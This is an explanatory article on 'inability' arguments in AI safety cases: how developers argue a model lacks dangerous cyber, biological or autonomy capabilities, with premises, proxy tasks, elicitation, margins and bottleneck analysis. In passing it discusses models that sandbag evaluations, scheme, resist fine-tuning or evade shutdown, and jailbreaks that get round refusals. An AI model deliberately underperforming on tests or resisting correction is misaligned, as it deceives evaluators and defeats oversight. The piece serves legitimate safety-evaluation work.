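# Inability arguments: showing that an AI model lacks dangerous capabilities

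## What an inability argument claims

An inability argument is the claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe because it would lack the skill to cause a particular harm, such as a biological attack, even if someone removed every safeguard. AI companies have used such arguments since at least 2023 to justify releasing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

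*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, gives the usual definition of an inability argument, in which developers claim that their "AI systems are incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting". A realistic setting is anywhere the system could plausibly end up, including an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. This also includes cases where the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone who has them can use to run and alter the model) and strangers then remove all its restrictions.

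The developer decides beforehand which outcomes are unacceptable. Clymer and colleagues consider catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and they count a system as the cause if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without its direct involvement. So the claim covers both a person who uses a chatbot to make a weapon and a program that acts on its own.

Clymer and colleagues treat the inability argument as one building block of a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough" in a given context of use. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore rigs need a regulator to approve their safety case before they receive a licence. A safety case has four parts: an objective the system must meet, arguments that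 it meets the objective, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the case holds. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. A developer making an inability argument must therefore give reasons to think the ability is absent, and not only report that it has seen no sign of danger.

"Could not" here means "is sufficiently unlikely to". Clymer and colleagues give an example limit of 0.1 per cent on the chance of catastrophe over the period the system is in use. Buhl and colleagues sketch a far stricter limit, under which even a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people is too high. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, decline to give a number, saying that nobody can yet reliably evaluate quantitative limits for these systems.

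### The four families of safety argument

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four families, which they illustrate with reasons to believe a robber will not steal a diamond. In an *inability* argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, so the diamond would be safe even on an unguarded table. In a *control* argument, he is an able adult in jail, and the diamond is safe for as long as the jail holds him. In a *trustworthiness* argument, he is free and able to steal the diamond, but he does not steal. In a *deference* argument, the owner believes the diamond is secure because the head of a security firm says so. For AI, the adviser would be another AI system whose judgement people have good reason to trust.

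Trained refusal is the case that newcomers most often mistake for inability. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to explain it. Users sometimes find a wording that gets round the refusal (a "jailbreak"), and anyone who holds the weights can try to train the refusal away. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats trained refusal and being "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified" as two examples of one "intrinsic" argument. But the stricter definition from 2024 separates them, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

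Developers can combine the families of argument. A control argument has the same form as an inability argument but applies to a model under restrictions. The developer shows that neither the users nor the model could get past the restrictions and then do the harm. In *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, predicts that developers who turn to safeguards will usually keep some inability claims as well. For instance, a developer who argues that safeguards stop people from misusing a model still has to show that the model is incapable of causing the harm intentionally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines arguments in this way when it discusses misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and later claims concern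 their behaviour and the measures that would limit the damage.

### The vocabulary, in an imaginary case

A company has trained a language model and wants to sell access to it. Its safety staff worry that a person with ordinary computer skills could use the model to break into the control system of a water utility. They write this down as a *risk model*, a description of who acts, how, and against what target.

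The staff cannot let the model attack a real utility, so they build thirty exercises on dummy networks. In each exercise, the model has to break in and find a hidden piece of text. Each is a *proxy task*, a safe stand-in for the harmful one. If the model fails at it, the staff take that as evidence that the model would also fail at the utility. Running the model on the exercises and scoring it is called a *capability evaluation*. It measures what the model can do, while other tests measure what it tends to do.

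Professional security testers have already worked through the exercises, the easiest in ten minutes and the hardest in two weeks. On their advice, the company sets its *threshold* at the exercises that take a professional two days. Once a model reaches this threshold, the company will no longer accept the claim of inability. Real thresholds are often descriptions in words. For example, OpenAI places a model at "Critical", the top level of its cyber risk scale, if it meets either of two conditions. One is that the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention.

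On its first run, the model solves only the ten-minute exercises. That result means little, because the staff gave it a one-line instruction and a single attempt. They then rewrite the instructions, allow more attempts and more computing time, and *fine-tune* the model (train it further) on worked solutions. They also build a *scaffold*, software that lets the model run commands, keep notes and try again after an error. This work to bring out the model's full ability is called *elicitation*. Afterward, the model solves exercises that take a professional an hour.

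The gap between one hour and two days is the *margin*. The company needs one because outsiders will keep improving prompts and scaffolds after the release, and Clymer and colleagues doubt that any team of testers will find the best scaffold for a given task beforehand. Anthropic included the same idea in an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles severe risks. Under that version, it would test whether a model's capabilities "fall sufficiently far below" the policy's thresholds.

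So far the staff have tested the model alone, but they fear what a person could do with it. A model that cannot finish an exercise by itself might still help a beginner through the hard parts. The company therefore recruits forty volunteers with ordinary computer skills and gives half of them the model and half only a search engine. The *uplift* is how much better the volunteers with the model do. Goemans and colleagues set their limit so that a non-expert with the model must not perform as well as an attacker one tier up, whom they call a cybersecurity apprentice.

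If the uplift turns out to be small, the company can argue inability. A single clean success on a two-day exercise would have refuted that claim, but failures, however many, only make it more believable. Clymer and colleagues likewise observe that a developer can show that a model has an ability by demonstrating it, but a model that fails may have an ability that the test did not bring out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further and lists upper bounds on capabilities among the things that evaluators cannot establish with present methods.

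The company's best reply is the margin between the model's test results and the threshold. Its staff may well have missed something, but the conclusion would be wrong only if they had missed enough to raise the model from tasks that take a professional an hour to tasks that take two days. This reply weakens as the margin shrinks. The AI Security Institute considers the argument good for systems of low enough capability, but holds that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the threshold. If the imaginary model had solved exercises that take a professional a day and a half, a slightly better scaffold could have raised it to the threshold.

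### Why developers relied on inability first

Goemans and colleagues consider inability the simplest and best understood reason a developer can give for expecting a system not to do some harmful thing. It is simple partly because nobody has to know the model's goals. A developer who argues from trustworthiness must show that the model will keep behaving well in untested circumstances, and must address the possibility that it behaves well only while it waits for a good opportunity to do otherwise. If the model could not do the harm anyway, the developer can leave those questions open. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of Google DeepMind's case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, notes that the company's claim "avoids the harder problem of proving alignment directly", alignment being the match between a model's aims and its developer's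 intentions.

Clymer and colleagues warn that more advanced systems might *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse on a test than they can. Once that is a serious possibility, a low score no longer shows what a model can do, so the tester has to consider the model's goals even when making an inability argument.

A developer who argues from inability also does not need to prove that safeguards work. A control argument fails if users get around the restrictions, or if attackers steal the weights and run the model elsewhere, which is why Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a precondition of such arguments. A weak model like GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is just as weak wherever it is copied. Clymer and colleagues still caution that, although GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, it is hard to rule out that better scaffolding will one day make a released model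 dangerous, so they ask for a large margin.

Clymer and colleagues judged that developers could build and run tests of dangerous capabilities without new research, although the assumptions behind using fine-tuning to elicit capabilities needed more study. They thought such tests could support very strong conclusions about weak models, but they rated the approach poorly for powerful ones, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities in question, such as earning money and copying itself on the internet. They expected developers to rely mostly on inability arguments at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and eventually on deference.

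Developers used this argument before anyone had written it down. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's risks and how it was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, reports that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and installing a language model on a new server. In preliminary tests, the group found GPT-4 "ineffective at autonomously replicating, acquiring resources, and avoiding being shut down".

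OpenAI disclosed large gaps in the passage as an inability argument. The testers could not fine-tune the model. They also did not have access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Both improvements bear on what had limited the earlier versions. The findings elsewhere in the card are more mixed. Outside experts judged GPT-4 poor at turning software flaws into working attacks. Testers playing weapons makers could not get it to design new biochemical substances, but in some cases it saved them several hours of research compared with a search engine.

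The AI Security Institute describes inability as the argument people implicitly make whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, similarly said in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that AI companies implicitly relied on low test scores to justify their releases. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues, Buhl and colleagues, and Goemans and colleagues each wrote the argument out in explicit steps. With these steps, a reviewer can see that the lack of fine-tuning in the GPT-4 tests leaves a premise unsupported, and can ask for the fine-tuning.

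Buhl and colleagues doubted that inability would remain the main argument for long, because models that keep improving must eventually cross the thresholds. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer around the start of 2025 that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". By late 2026 developers had stopped claiming inability for some harms. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, and Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists recent models that the company treats as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For more demanding harms, such as developing new weapons of these kinds, Anthropic still relied on the finding that its models were not capable enough.

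## Writing the claim and laying out its premises

A claim such as "this model cannot carry out cyberattacks" is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify which attacks count or who is using the model. The AI Security Institute therefore lists a precise claim about what "safe" means as one of the things a developer needs.

### Scoping the claim

The company in the water-utility example might write, "Until the end of June, a person with ordinary computer skills, $1,000 and a few weeks could not use version 3 of our model to break into a water utility's control system, even with the model's safeguards removed and with any tools that such a person could realistically add." This claim specifies the harm, the actor, the system, the access and the period.

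The company also has to choose how strong a claim to make about the harm. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with a more limited one, such as that the probability of damage above a stated sum is below a stated percentage. The first claim is stronger, but the company may be able to support the second with more confidence.

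For the actor, Goemans and colleagues describe seven tiers of attacker by skill, money and time. The "technical non-expert", near the bottom, could be a data analyst who knows little about security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks. One tier up, the cybersecurity apprentice has the same budget but one to three years of professional experience. The top tier is a well-resourced state, which may spend up to a billion dollars and several years on one operation. Evidence that a model does not help the data analyst does not show whether it would help the state.

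Goemans and colleagues take "the system" to include the model, the prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolds that people would typically use with it, and their computing budget and internet access. The claim covers only one version of the model, so its successor needs a new case. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

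The kind of access people have to a model determines which settings are realistic. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it, but nobody can recall published weights, so Goemans and colleagues expect a safety case for an open release to need more foresight. If a company relies on keeping the weights secret to stop attackers from fine-tuning its model, its argument is partly a control argument, and it should say so in the claim.

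Finally, the claim needs an end date. Clymer and colleagues call the period it covers the "deployment window" and want regulators to reassess the system before anyone extends the window, as regulators in other industries do when they renew certificates.

### The six premises

Clymer and colleagues give inability arguments a standard structure with six premises.

**A red team has identified strategies for causing the harm.** A red team is a group that thinks and acts as an attacker would, and here it assumes that the model is unrestricted. In examples from Clymer and colleagues, terrorists ask a chatbot for a detailed bioweapon "cookbook", or an AI system copies itself across the internet and earns money until it has substantial resources.

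**A model that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot carry out the strategies.** The example task for the bioweapon strategy is to answer more than half of a set of questions on bioweapon development correctly. The example for the self-copying strategy is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. For the premise to hold, success at the task must be necessary for the harm, but it need not be sufficient. The Mechanical Turk task may not meet this requirement, since a model that cannot open an account there might earn money some other way.

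**The model fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning.** The red team can do the tasks itself and train the model on those solutions. Clymer and colleagues called this the gold standard in 2024. They considered failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence, because that method rewards a model for its own successful attempts, and a model that never finds a solution gets no reward to learn from.

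**Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability to do the tasks.** Without this premise, a model's failure would not show that it lacks the ability. The testers may have used too few worked solutions, or the model may be able to do the task by a method the solutions did not show.

**The model will remain unable to do the tasks throughout the deployment window.** Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that cannot develop biological weapons at release but keeps learning from its users. After hundreds of conversations with biology professors, it might infer the steps it had been missing. Outsiders might also train a published model to develop such weapons. To support the premise, the developer can keep testing the model after release, but this helps only if the weights are secure. The developer can also forecast the model's capabilities and show that they will stay well below the level the tasks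 require.

**The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with users and the AI system.** Clymer and colleagues accept that any red team will miss some strategies. To compare the team with human attackers, the developer has to work out who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how badly they want to cause a catastrophe. A model might also think of strategies that no human considered, so Clymer and colleagues suggest testing how well the model plans.

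### The logical form

In short, the argument runs: if the model could cause the harm, it would pass the test; it fails the test; so it could not cause the harm. Logicians call this form *modus tollens*, and it is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Any doubt therefore has to fall on the premises, and most of it falls on the opening "if". Written out in full, with S for the red team's strategies and T for the matching tasks, the argument is a chain:

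- If the model could cause the harm at all, it could do so by at least one strategy S on the red team's list.
- If it could carry out S, it could do the matching task T.
- If it could do T, the fine-tuned model would pass the test of T.
- The fine-tuned model failed every test.
- So the model could not cause the harm at the time of testing, and it will stay that way until the window closes.

A reviewer can check from records that the red team produced a list of strategies and that the fine-tuned model failed. The other four premises are general claims about strategies that nobody wrote down, every way of doing the harm without the proxy skill, every elicitation method that the testers did not try, and the future. One counterexample can refute any of them. For example, if a new scaffold lets the same model solve a task it had failed, the testers had not brought out its full ability. But no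 number of failed tests can establish these premises, because the developer needs them to draw any conclusion from a failed test.

The number of premises depends on what the developer tests. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which concerns models that deceive or pressure people, distinguishes direct from indirect inability arguments. In a direct argument, the developer has the model attempt the whole attack in a scenario close to real use, which for manipulation means recruiting human participants. In an indirect argument, the developer shows that the model lacks a skill the attack is assumed to require, such as strategic planning. Indirect tests are easier to run, but the argument then also needs the general premise that nobody can complete the attack without that skill.

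### A worked template for cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues applied this reasoning to offensive cyber capabilities, using a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. The writer starts with a broad claim and either breaks it into parts or replaces it with a similar claim that is easier to test. The writer repeats this until each remaining claim is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. Each step can include a side-claim stating its assumptions.

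The top-level objective is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Similar claims cover other dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons. Goemans and colleagues assume that someone else has already decided how much risk is acceptable, taking the system's benefits into account.

They then divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. Testers cannot build exercises for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the developer instead promises to watch for them, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the system offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues record two defeaters: damage may occur before monitoring detects the attack, and a company has strong incentives not to shut down its own product. This branch depends on what the developer will do rather than on what the model cannot do, so it is not really an inability argument.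 Barrett and colleagues add that the risk of monitoring missing a novel attack is hard to assess because nobody knows what the attack would look like.

For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models like the one for the water utility. In the main example, the system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as power or water supply. "Helps" means raising the non-expert by at least one tier. The developer must evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated skills. The reasoning is that a model that cannot enable a simple attack is unlikely to enable a difficult one. A defeater here is that governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may not know which attacks are easy.

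This reasoning also assumes that what is hard for people is hard for AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which discusses a different inability case, leaves open the defeater that an AI might use strategies "with no human analogue". If it did, comparing it with human skill could understate the risk.

The developer must then turn the risk model into a set of proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues choose capture-the-flag exercises, the kind that the water-utility company built. A computer can mark these by checking whether the player has found a hidden piece of text (the "flag"). One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. For each set, the developer identifies the score that corresponds to an apprentice, ideally after watching people at each tier attempt the exercises with only a search engine. Goemans and colleagues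 warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does badly, and that separate scores may miss what a model can do when it combines skills.

Finally, the developer decides whether to test the model alone, test it with hints from a human expert, or give it to volunteers and measure their uplift. The lowest-level claim is now narrow enough to settle with test records: in automated tests with human oversight, the system did not score above the apprentice baseline on the flaw-finding exercises.

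A low score still needs explaining, and Goemans and colleagues consider two ways in which it could mislead. The evaluators may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have sandbagged. They list three defeaters:

- People who find better ways to use a model may keep them secret.
- A state may own data, such as a private collection of software flaws, that would make fine-tuning work better for it than it did for the evaluators.
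- A scheming model might resist fine-tuning, although they think this would require a sudden jump in capability.

To account for secret improvements and private data, they suggest setting the threshold low enough that somewhat better performance in the real world would still not be dangerous.

### What the template leaves unsupported

At nearly every level, Goemans and colleagues add a completeness claim, which states that the list of parts below it leaves nothing out. They expect the developer to justify some of these claims, for example by asking outside experts to check the choice of risk models. They assume three others without evidence.

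One of the three is that conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks. This is true by definition, because "novel" just means "not conventional". Another is that the only things that matter about the proxy tasks are which tasks are chosen and where the thresholds are set, which is plausible but not true by definition.

The remaining assumption is that weak effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test might miss an ability. This assumption is less safe than the division of attacks. A model underperforms either on purpose or not, but weak effort doesn't cover every case of the second kind, because Goemans and colleagues define it as falling short of what the attacker could "reasonably" be foreseen to achieve. If someone discovers a technique that nobody could have foreseen, the test missed the ability without either weak effort or sandbagging.

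The strict meaning of "uplift" leaves another gap. Suppose a model lets a non-expert attack a thousand small firms at once, using a method he could already have used on one. He has not risen a tier, so the claim still holds, but the damage could be large. Goemans and colleagues say that later work should account for larger and more frequent attacks, and for AI systems that act alone. In their checklist for inability arguments, Barrett and colleagues warn of a related mistake, in which an author may use "uplift" in a stricter sense in the upper claims than in the lower claims meant to support them. They also warn against circular arguments, such as those based on a test whose designers assumed from the start that AI systems lack the ability in question.

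In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to publish every assumption behind their evaluations, including ones like these, and to justify each one to outside experts. Developers could withhold an assumption from publication only if publishing it would give attackers ideas. In their view, if the developer of a high-risk system cannot show that the assumptions very probably hold, development should stop. They would still run the tests in that case, because the results are informative, but would not let the developer cite the results as proof of safety.

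How much this would demand depends on the harm. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think the main assumptions could be justified in principle, because evaluators only have to match what human attackers can find and do. Evaluators can also have access that the public lacks, such as to a version of the model without safety training. In their later paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they note that this advantage mostly disappears if the weights leak. They see no current way to justify the assumptions for AI systems that act on their own, since such a system might cause harm in a way that does not require the proxy skill. Under their rule, a developer could perhaps make an inability argument about a data analyst with a chatbot, but not about a misaligned model.

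Goemans and colleagues make a more modest case for writing the assumptions down. They concede that some claims in their template could be false, which would invalidate the conclusion, but they expect even an imperfect case to expose specific disagreements. The AI Security Institute reports that feedback during drafting exposed many of them. Critics of Google DeepMind's scheming case likewise said its explicit structure gave them "an excellent concrete argument to inspect". This is a good reason to write the argument out, but it does not answer Barnett and Thiergart's question of what a developer may do when the critics turn out to be right.

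### Adding up the doubts

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, and they suggest that later authors attach probabilities. Suppose a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each of the six premises. The argument needs all six, so her confidence in the whole depends on how the doubts overlap. Picture a hundred equally likely ways the world could be, with each premise false in five of them:

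- If no two premises are ever false together, at least one is false in thirty of the hundred, and confidence in the whole is 70 per cent.
- If all six are false in the same five cases, confidence is 95 per cent.
- If the premises are independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the others, confidence is 0.95 multiplied by itself six times, or about 74 per cent.

The lowest figure comes from Barrett and colleagues' "sum of doubts" method, and the figure for independent premises comes from their "product" method. Doubts add up exactly only when no two premises can be false at once, not when the doubts are independent, as they write. They applied both methods to a small, seven-component fragment of the cyber template and found that 95 per cent confidence in the whole required about 99.3 per cent in each component. With six premises, each would need a little over 99 per cent.

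The premises are probably not independent. The same team usually lists the strategies, designs the tasks and runs the fine-tuning, so a rushed or biased team could get several premises wrong at once. If confidence in each premise stays the same, this dependence raises the total confidence above 74 per cent, though a reviewer who suspects the team should also lower her confidence in each premise. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a general method for safety cases, describes confidence as a "weakest link" phenomenon. If five premises were certain and confidence in the sixth were 60 per cent, the total would be 60 per cent, and more work on the other five would not raise it.

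Finding a basis for the 95 per cent is much harder. Barrett and colleagues prompted fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to act as experts and estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. The estimates were between 62 and 73 per cent for seven of them, and 19 per cent for the eighth, a scheming model that resists fine-tuning. Repeated runs gave similar figures, but consistency between runs of one model is no substitute for the judgement of a panel of experts, so these numbers deserve little weight. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 safety-case practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively. The numbers may be more useful for comparing premises to find which one most needs work.

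With 74 per cent confidence in the argument, the chance of catastrophe may be lower than 26 per cent, because even if a premise is false, the model may be harmless or nobody may try to misuse it. But suppose the limit is 0.1 per cent, the example Clymer and colleagues give, and there is no risk as long as all six premises hold. The developer would then have to show that, if a premise fails, the chance of catastrophe is below about 0.4 per cent. The six premises can't show this, so the developer would need other evidence, such as how many people want to cause such a harm or how well safeguards would stop them.

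## Finding the steps that every route to harm must pass

Two of the six premises are that the red team has found the routes to harm that matter, and that those routes require the abilities that the proxy tasks test. To support both, a developer breaks each route into steps and looks for a *bottleneck capability*, an ability that anyone would need to complete the route. If the model lacks this ability and can't supply it to a user, its skill at the other steps doesn't matter. Google DeepMind, for example, argued that its model could not scheme because it lacked stealth and awareness of its own situation.

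### Breaking a route into steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes two methods that engineers in other dangerous industries use to analyze risk. A fault tree works backward from a disaster to every combination of causes that could produce it, while an event tree works forward from a single event to its possible consequences. A fault tree suits an inability argument better, because the red team starts from the harm named in the claim and has to ask what else could lead to it.

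Security professionals often divide a network attack into seven stages, using a list from the defence company Lockheed Martin. In the water-utility example, the stages would be reconnaissance (studying the utility), weaponization (preparing malicious software), delivery (getting it to the network), exploitation (using a flaw to run it), installation (making sure it stays there), command and control (directing it from outside), and actions on objectives (interfering with the water supply).

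OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* uses five stages for biological weapons: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. In its experiment, people with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate and complete answers than people with only the internet. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) uses six steps: insight, idea, sequence, biosystem, testing and dispersal. The testing step, in which the pathogen is tested on living things, isn't a separate stage in OpenAI's list, and according to the 2024 paper, some attackers may skip steps. So a developer can't assume that a stage is necessary just because it appears on a published list.

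The steps also depend on the weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, has one list of steps for chemical and biological attacks, one for radiological attacks and one for nuclear attacks. The nuclear list has no production step but includes crossing an international border, to match a scenario based on real cases. The researchers gave volunteers the type of weapon, the agent and the target, and asked them to plan only the remaining steps, so the study can't show whether a model helps someone choose an agent or a target.

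Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind looked for bottlenecks in network attacks by drawing on records of real break-ins and asking experts to compare the resources that each stage of some past attacks had taken. Their paper, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, defines a bottleneck as a stage that presents significant hurdles for the attacker. According to Murray and colleagues, the DeepMind team counted any step that took at least a tenth of the attack's resources.

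This definition suits defenders, who want to know where AI would save attackers the most effort. An inability argument needs a stricter one that covers only the steps no attacker can avoid, however little they cost. An attacker may spend half his budget on a step he could have skipped. The ratings in *Towards Risk Analysis* call for the same caution because they describe how difficult a step is, not whether it is necessary. The paper, which calls the ratings notional, puts creating and testing the pathogen high on time, cost, knowledge and resources, and the three earlier steps low on all four.

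### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a route has three necessary steps, and an attacker who uses the model has a 0.9 chance of completing the first, 0.5 the second and 0.02 the third. He can't complete the route without completing the hardest step, so his chance of completing the route is at most 0.02. In general, for necessary steps A₁ to Aₙ:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) ≤ the smallest of P(A₁), P(A₂), …, P(Aₙ)

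This bound holds however the steps depend on each other, and the developer needs no estimates for the easier steps. But the 0.02 must be the attacker's chance of completing the step over all the tries he can make. If it is instead his chance per try, and the tries are independent, fifty tries give him a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Multiplying the three figures gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.009, less than half the bound. But this is correct only if the steps are independent, and they tend not to be, because an attacker who can do the hardest step can usually do the easier ones. If ninety out of a hundred attackers can do the first step, fifty of those ninety can also do the second, and two of those fifty can also do the third, then two in a hundred complete the route. That is a rate of 0.02, equal to the bound.

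Multiplying the chances for each step does give the right answer if each one is the chance of success for attackers who have already completed the earlier steps. In this example, the result is 0.9 × 0.556 × 0.04, or 0.02 again. Gupta and colleagues had experts estimate the chance of success for each step of a plan and, separately, the chance that the whole plan would lead to the weapon's release. Comparing the step estimates with the overall estimate would give a rough idea of whether the experts thought the steps were independent.

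When an attacker has several routes, the chance that at least one works is no more than the sum of their separate chances. If each of twenty routes has at most a 0.02 chance of working, the total could be as high as 0.4, or about 0.33 if the routes are independent. But if all twenty depend on the same step, and the attacker has at most a 0.02 chance of completing it, the total is at most 0.02. A developer should therefore look for one step that every route shares, rather than a different obstacle on each. The bound doesn't cover a route that the red team missed if that route avoids the shared step.

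Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modeled a biological attack as a chain of independent steps to examine who would be behind it. They assumed that weak actors far outnumber powerful ones, and that power improves an actor's chance at each step. In their model, the culprit is probably a powerful actor, but weak actors quickly become more likely as the number of necessary steps falls. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most. An AI model that lets people skip steps could therefore change which attackers the developer has to worry about, even if the remaining steps are as hard as before.

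### Testing a claimed bottleneck

A step may be common but not necessary. The company in the water-utility example might wrongly claim that an attacker must exploit a software flaw to get in. An attacker with a stolen password could log in instead, and a model that is bad at exploiting flaws could still help him with the rest of the attack.

Whether a step is necessary also depends on which harm the claim covers. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had "considerable wealth and scientific expertise", according to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, but it failed in ten attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin through the air of a city, which suggests that airborne release is hard. The Rajneesh movement in the United States didn't need airborne release in 1984, when it put *Salmonella* in salad bars. A developer might therefore treat airborne release as a bottleneck for a particular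 kind of mass-casualty attack, but not for biological attacks in general.

A necessary step is not a bottleneck if the attacker can recruit an accomplice, pay a supplier or use another tool to do it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced test questions on hazardous knowledge, discusses the objection that the "true" bottleneck for biological weapons is getting materials and equipment. It replies that outsourcing and laboratory automation may remove this obstacle, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get past it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes specialised biological AI tools as parts of increasingly automated workflows. A language model that can't do a step itself can still get an attacker past it if the model can operate a tool that does the step.

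Which steps every route must pass depends on the attacker's budget, which is one reason to state the budget in the claim. A state can hire a team of specialists that a data analyst with $1,000 couldn't afford. These steps can also change while the model stays the same, for example if a new service starts selling something attackers previously had to make themselves.

For biological weapons, outside reviewers often can't check any of this. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks is kept confidential to prevent misuse. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national authorities on a similar problem in cybersecurity. Such cooperation may help the developer choose better tests, but the public still couldn't check the choice.

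### Testing the easiest route first

A red team may list far more routes than anyone can test. Goemans and colleagues recommend evaluating at least the easiest risk models, which makes the work manageable. This rule is sound when the harder routes require everything the easiest one does and more, for example when the attacker must find one simple flaw on the easy route but several difficult ones on the hard route.

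The rule can mislead when the routes need different skills. Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on fifty exercises. It solved four of the eight easy ones, four of the twenty-eight medium ones and one of the twelve hard ones, so tasks that were harder for people were also harder for the model. But its success rate was 40 per cent on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and 6.25 per cent on exploiting flaws. If a developer had tested it only on an easy route that required exploiting flaws, it would probably have failed, and that failure would have revealed little about a harder route that required stealth. The scores are long out of date, but a newer model's skills could be just as uneven.

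A model may also help strong attackers more than weak ones. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports a discussion of biological risk in which several participants worried that general-purpose models would lower barriers for many people, while others worried that specialised tools would increase what sophisticated attackers could do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of AI on nine kinds of cyberattack and finds no consistent tendency for it to help either low-level or high-level attackers more. The estimates come from experts and from language models playing experts, and the paper advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. But if the finding is right, a model's failure to help attackers on an easy route is only weak evidence that it wouldn't help them on a hard one.

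If the easiest route is one the attacker can already complete, a test would show no uplift because he has little left to gain. The developer should therefore start with the easiest route that he cannot yet complete.

### The dispute over hands-on skill

In 2024, many people thought the main protection against biological misuse lay outside the model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that access to information is only one part of the chain, because someone must also make a pathogen and release it before anyone is harmed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported that versions of its open-weight models without refusals seemed able to bring together relevant information on all five stages of creating a biological threat. A developer can hardly claim that such a model lacks the information to plan an attack.

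Having the information doesn't always improve a user's plan. Gupta and colleagues compared plans from volunteers with a little scientific education, some of whom had a model while others had only a search engine. Experts sometimes rated the model's help as equivalent to expert instruction, but the study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. No volunteer tried to carry out a plan, so the study can't show how many would have failed in a laboratory.

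People who think novices would fail usually point to *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is hard to put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea in the natural sciences to Michael Polanyi, who argued that scientists rely on learned practices and traditions as well as explicit methods. A biologist may see at a glance that a cell culture is unhealthy without being able to say how she knows. If this kind of skill is needed and people can learn it only by practice, a chatbot can't give it to a novice.

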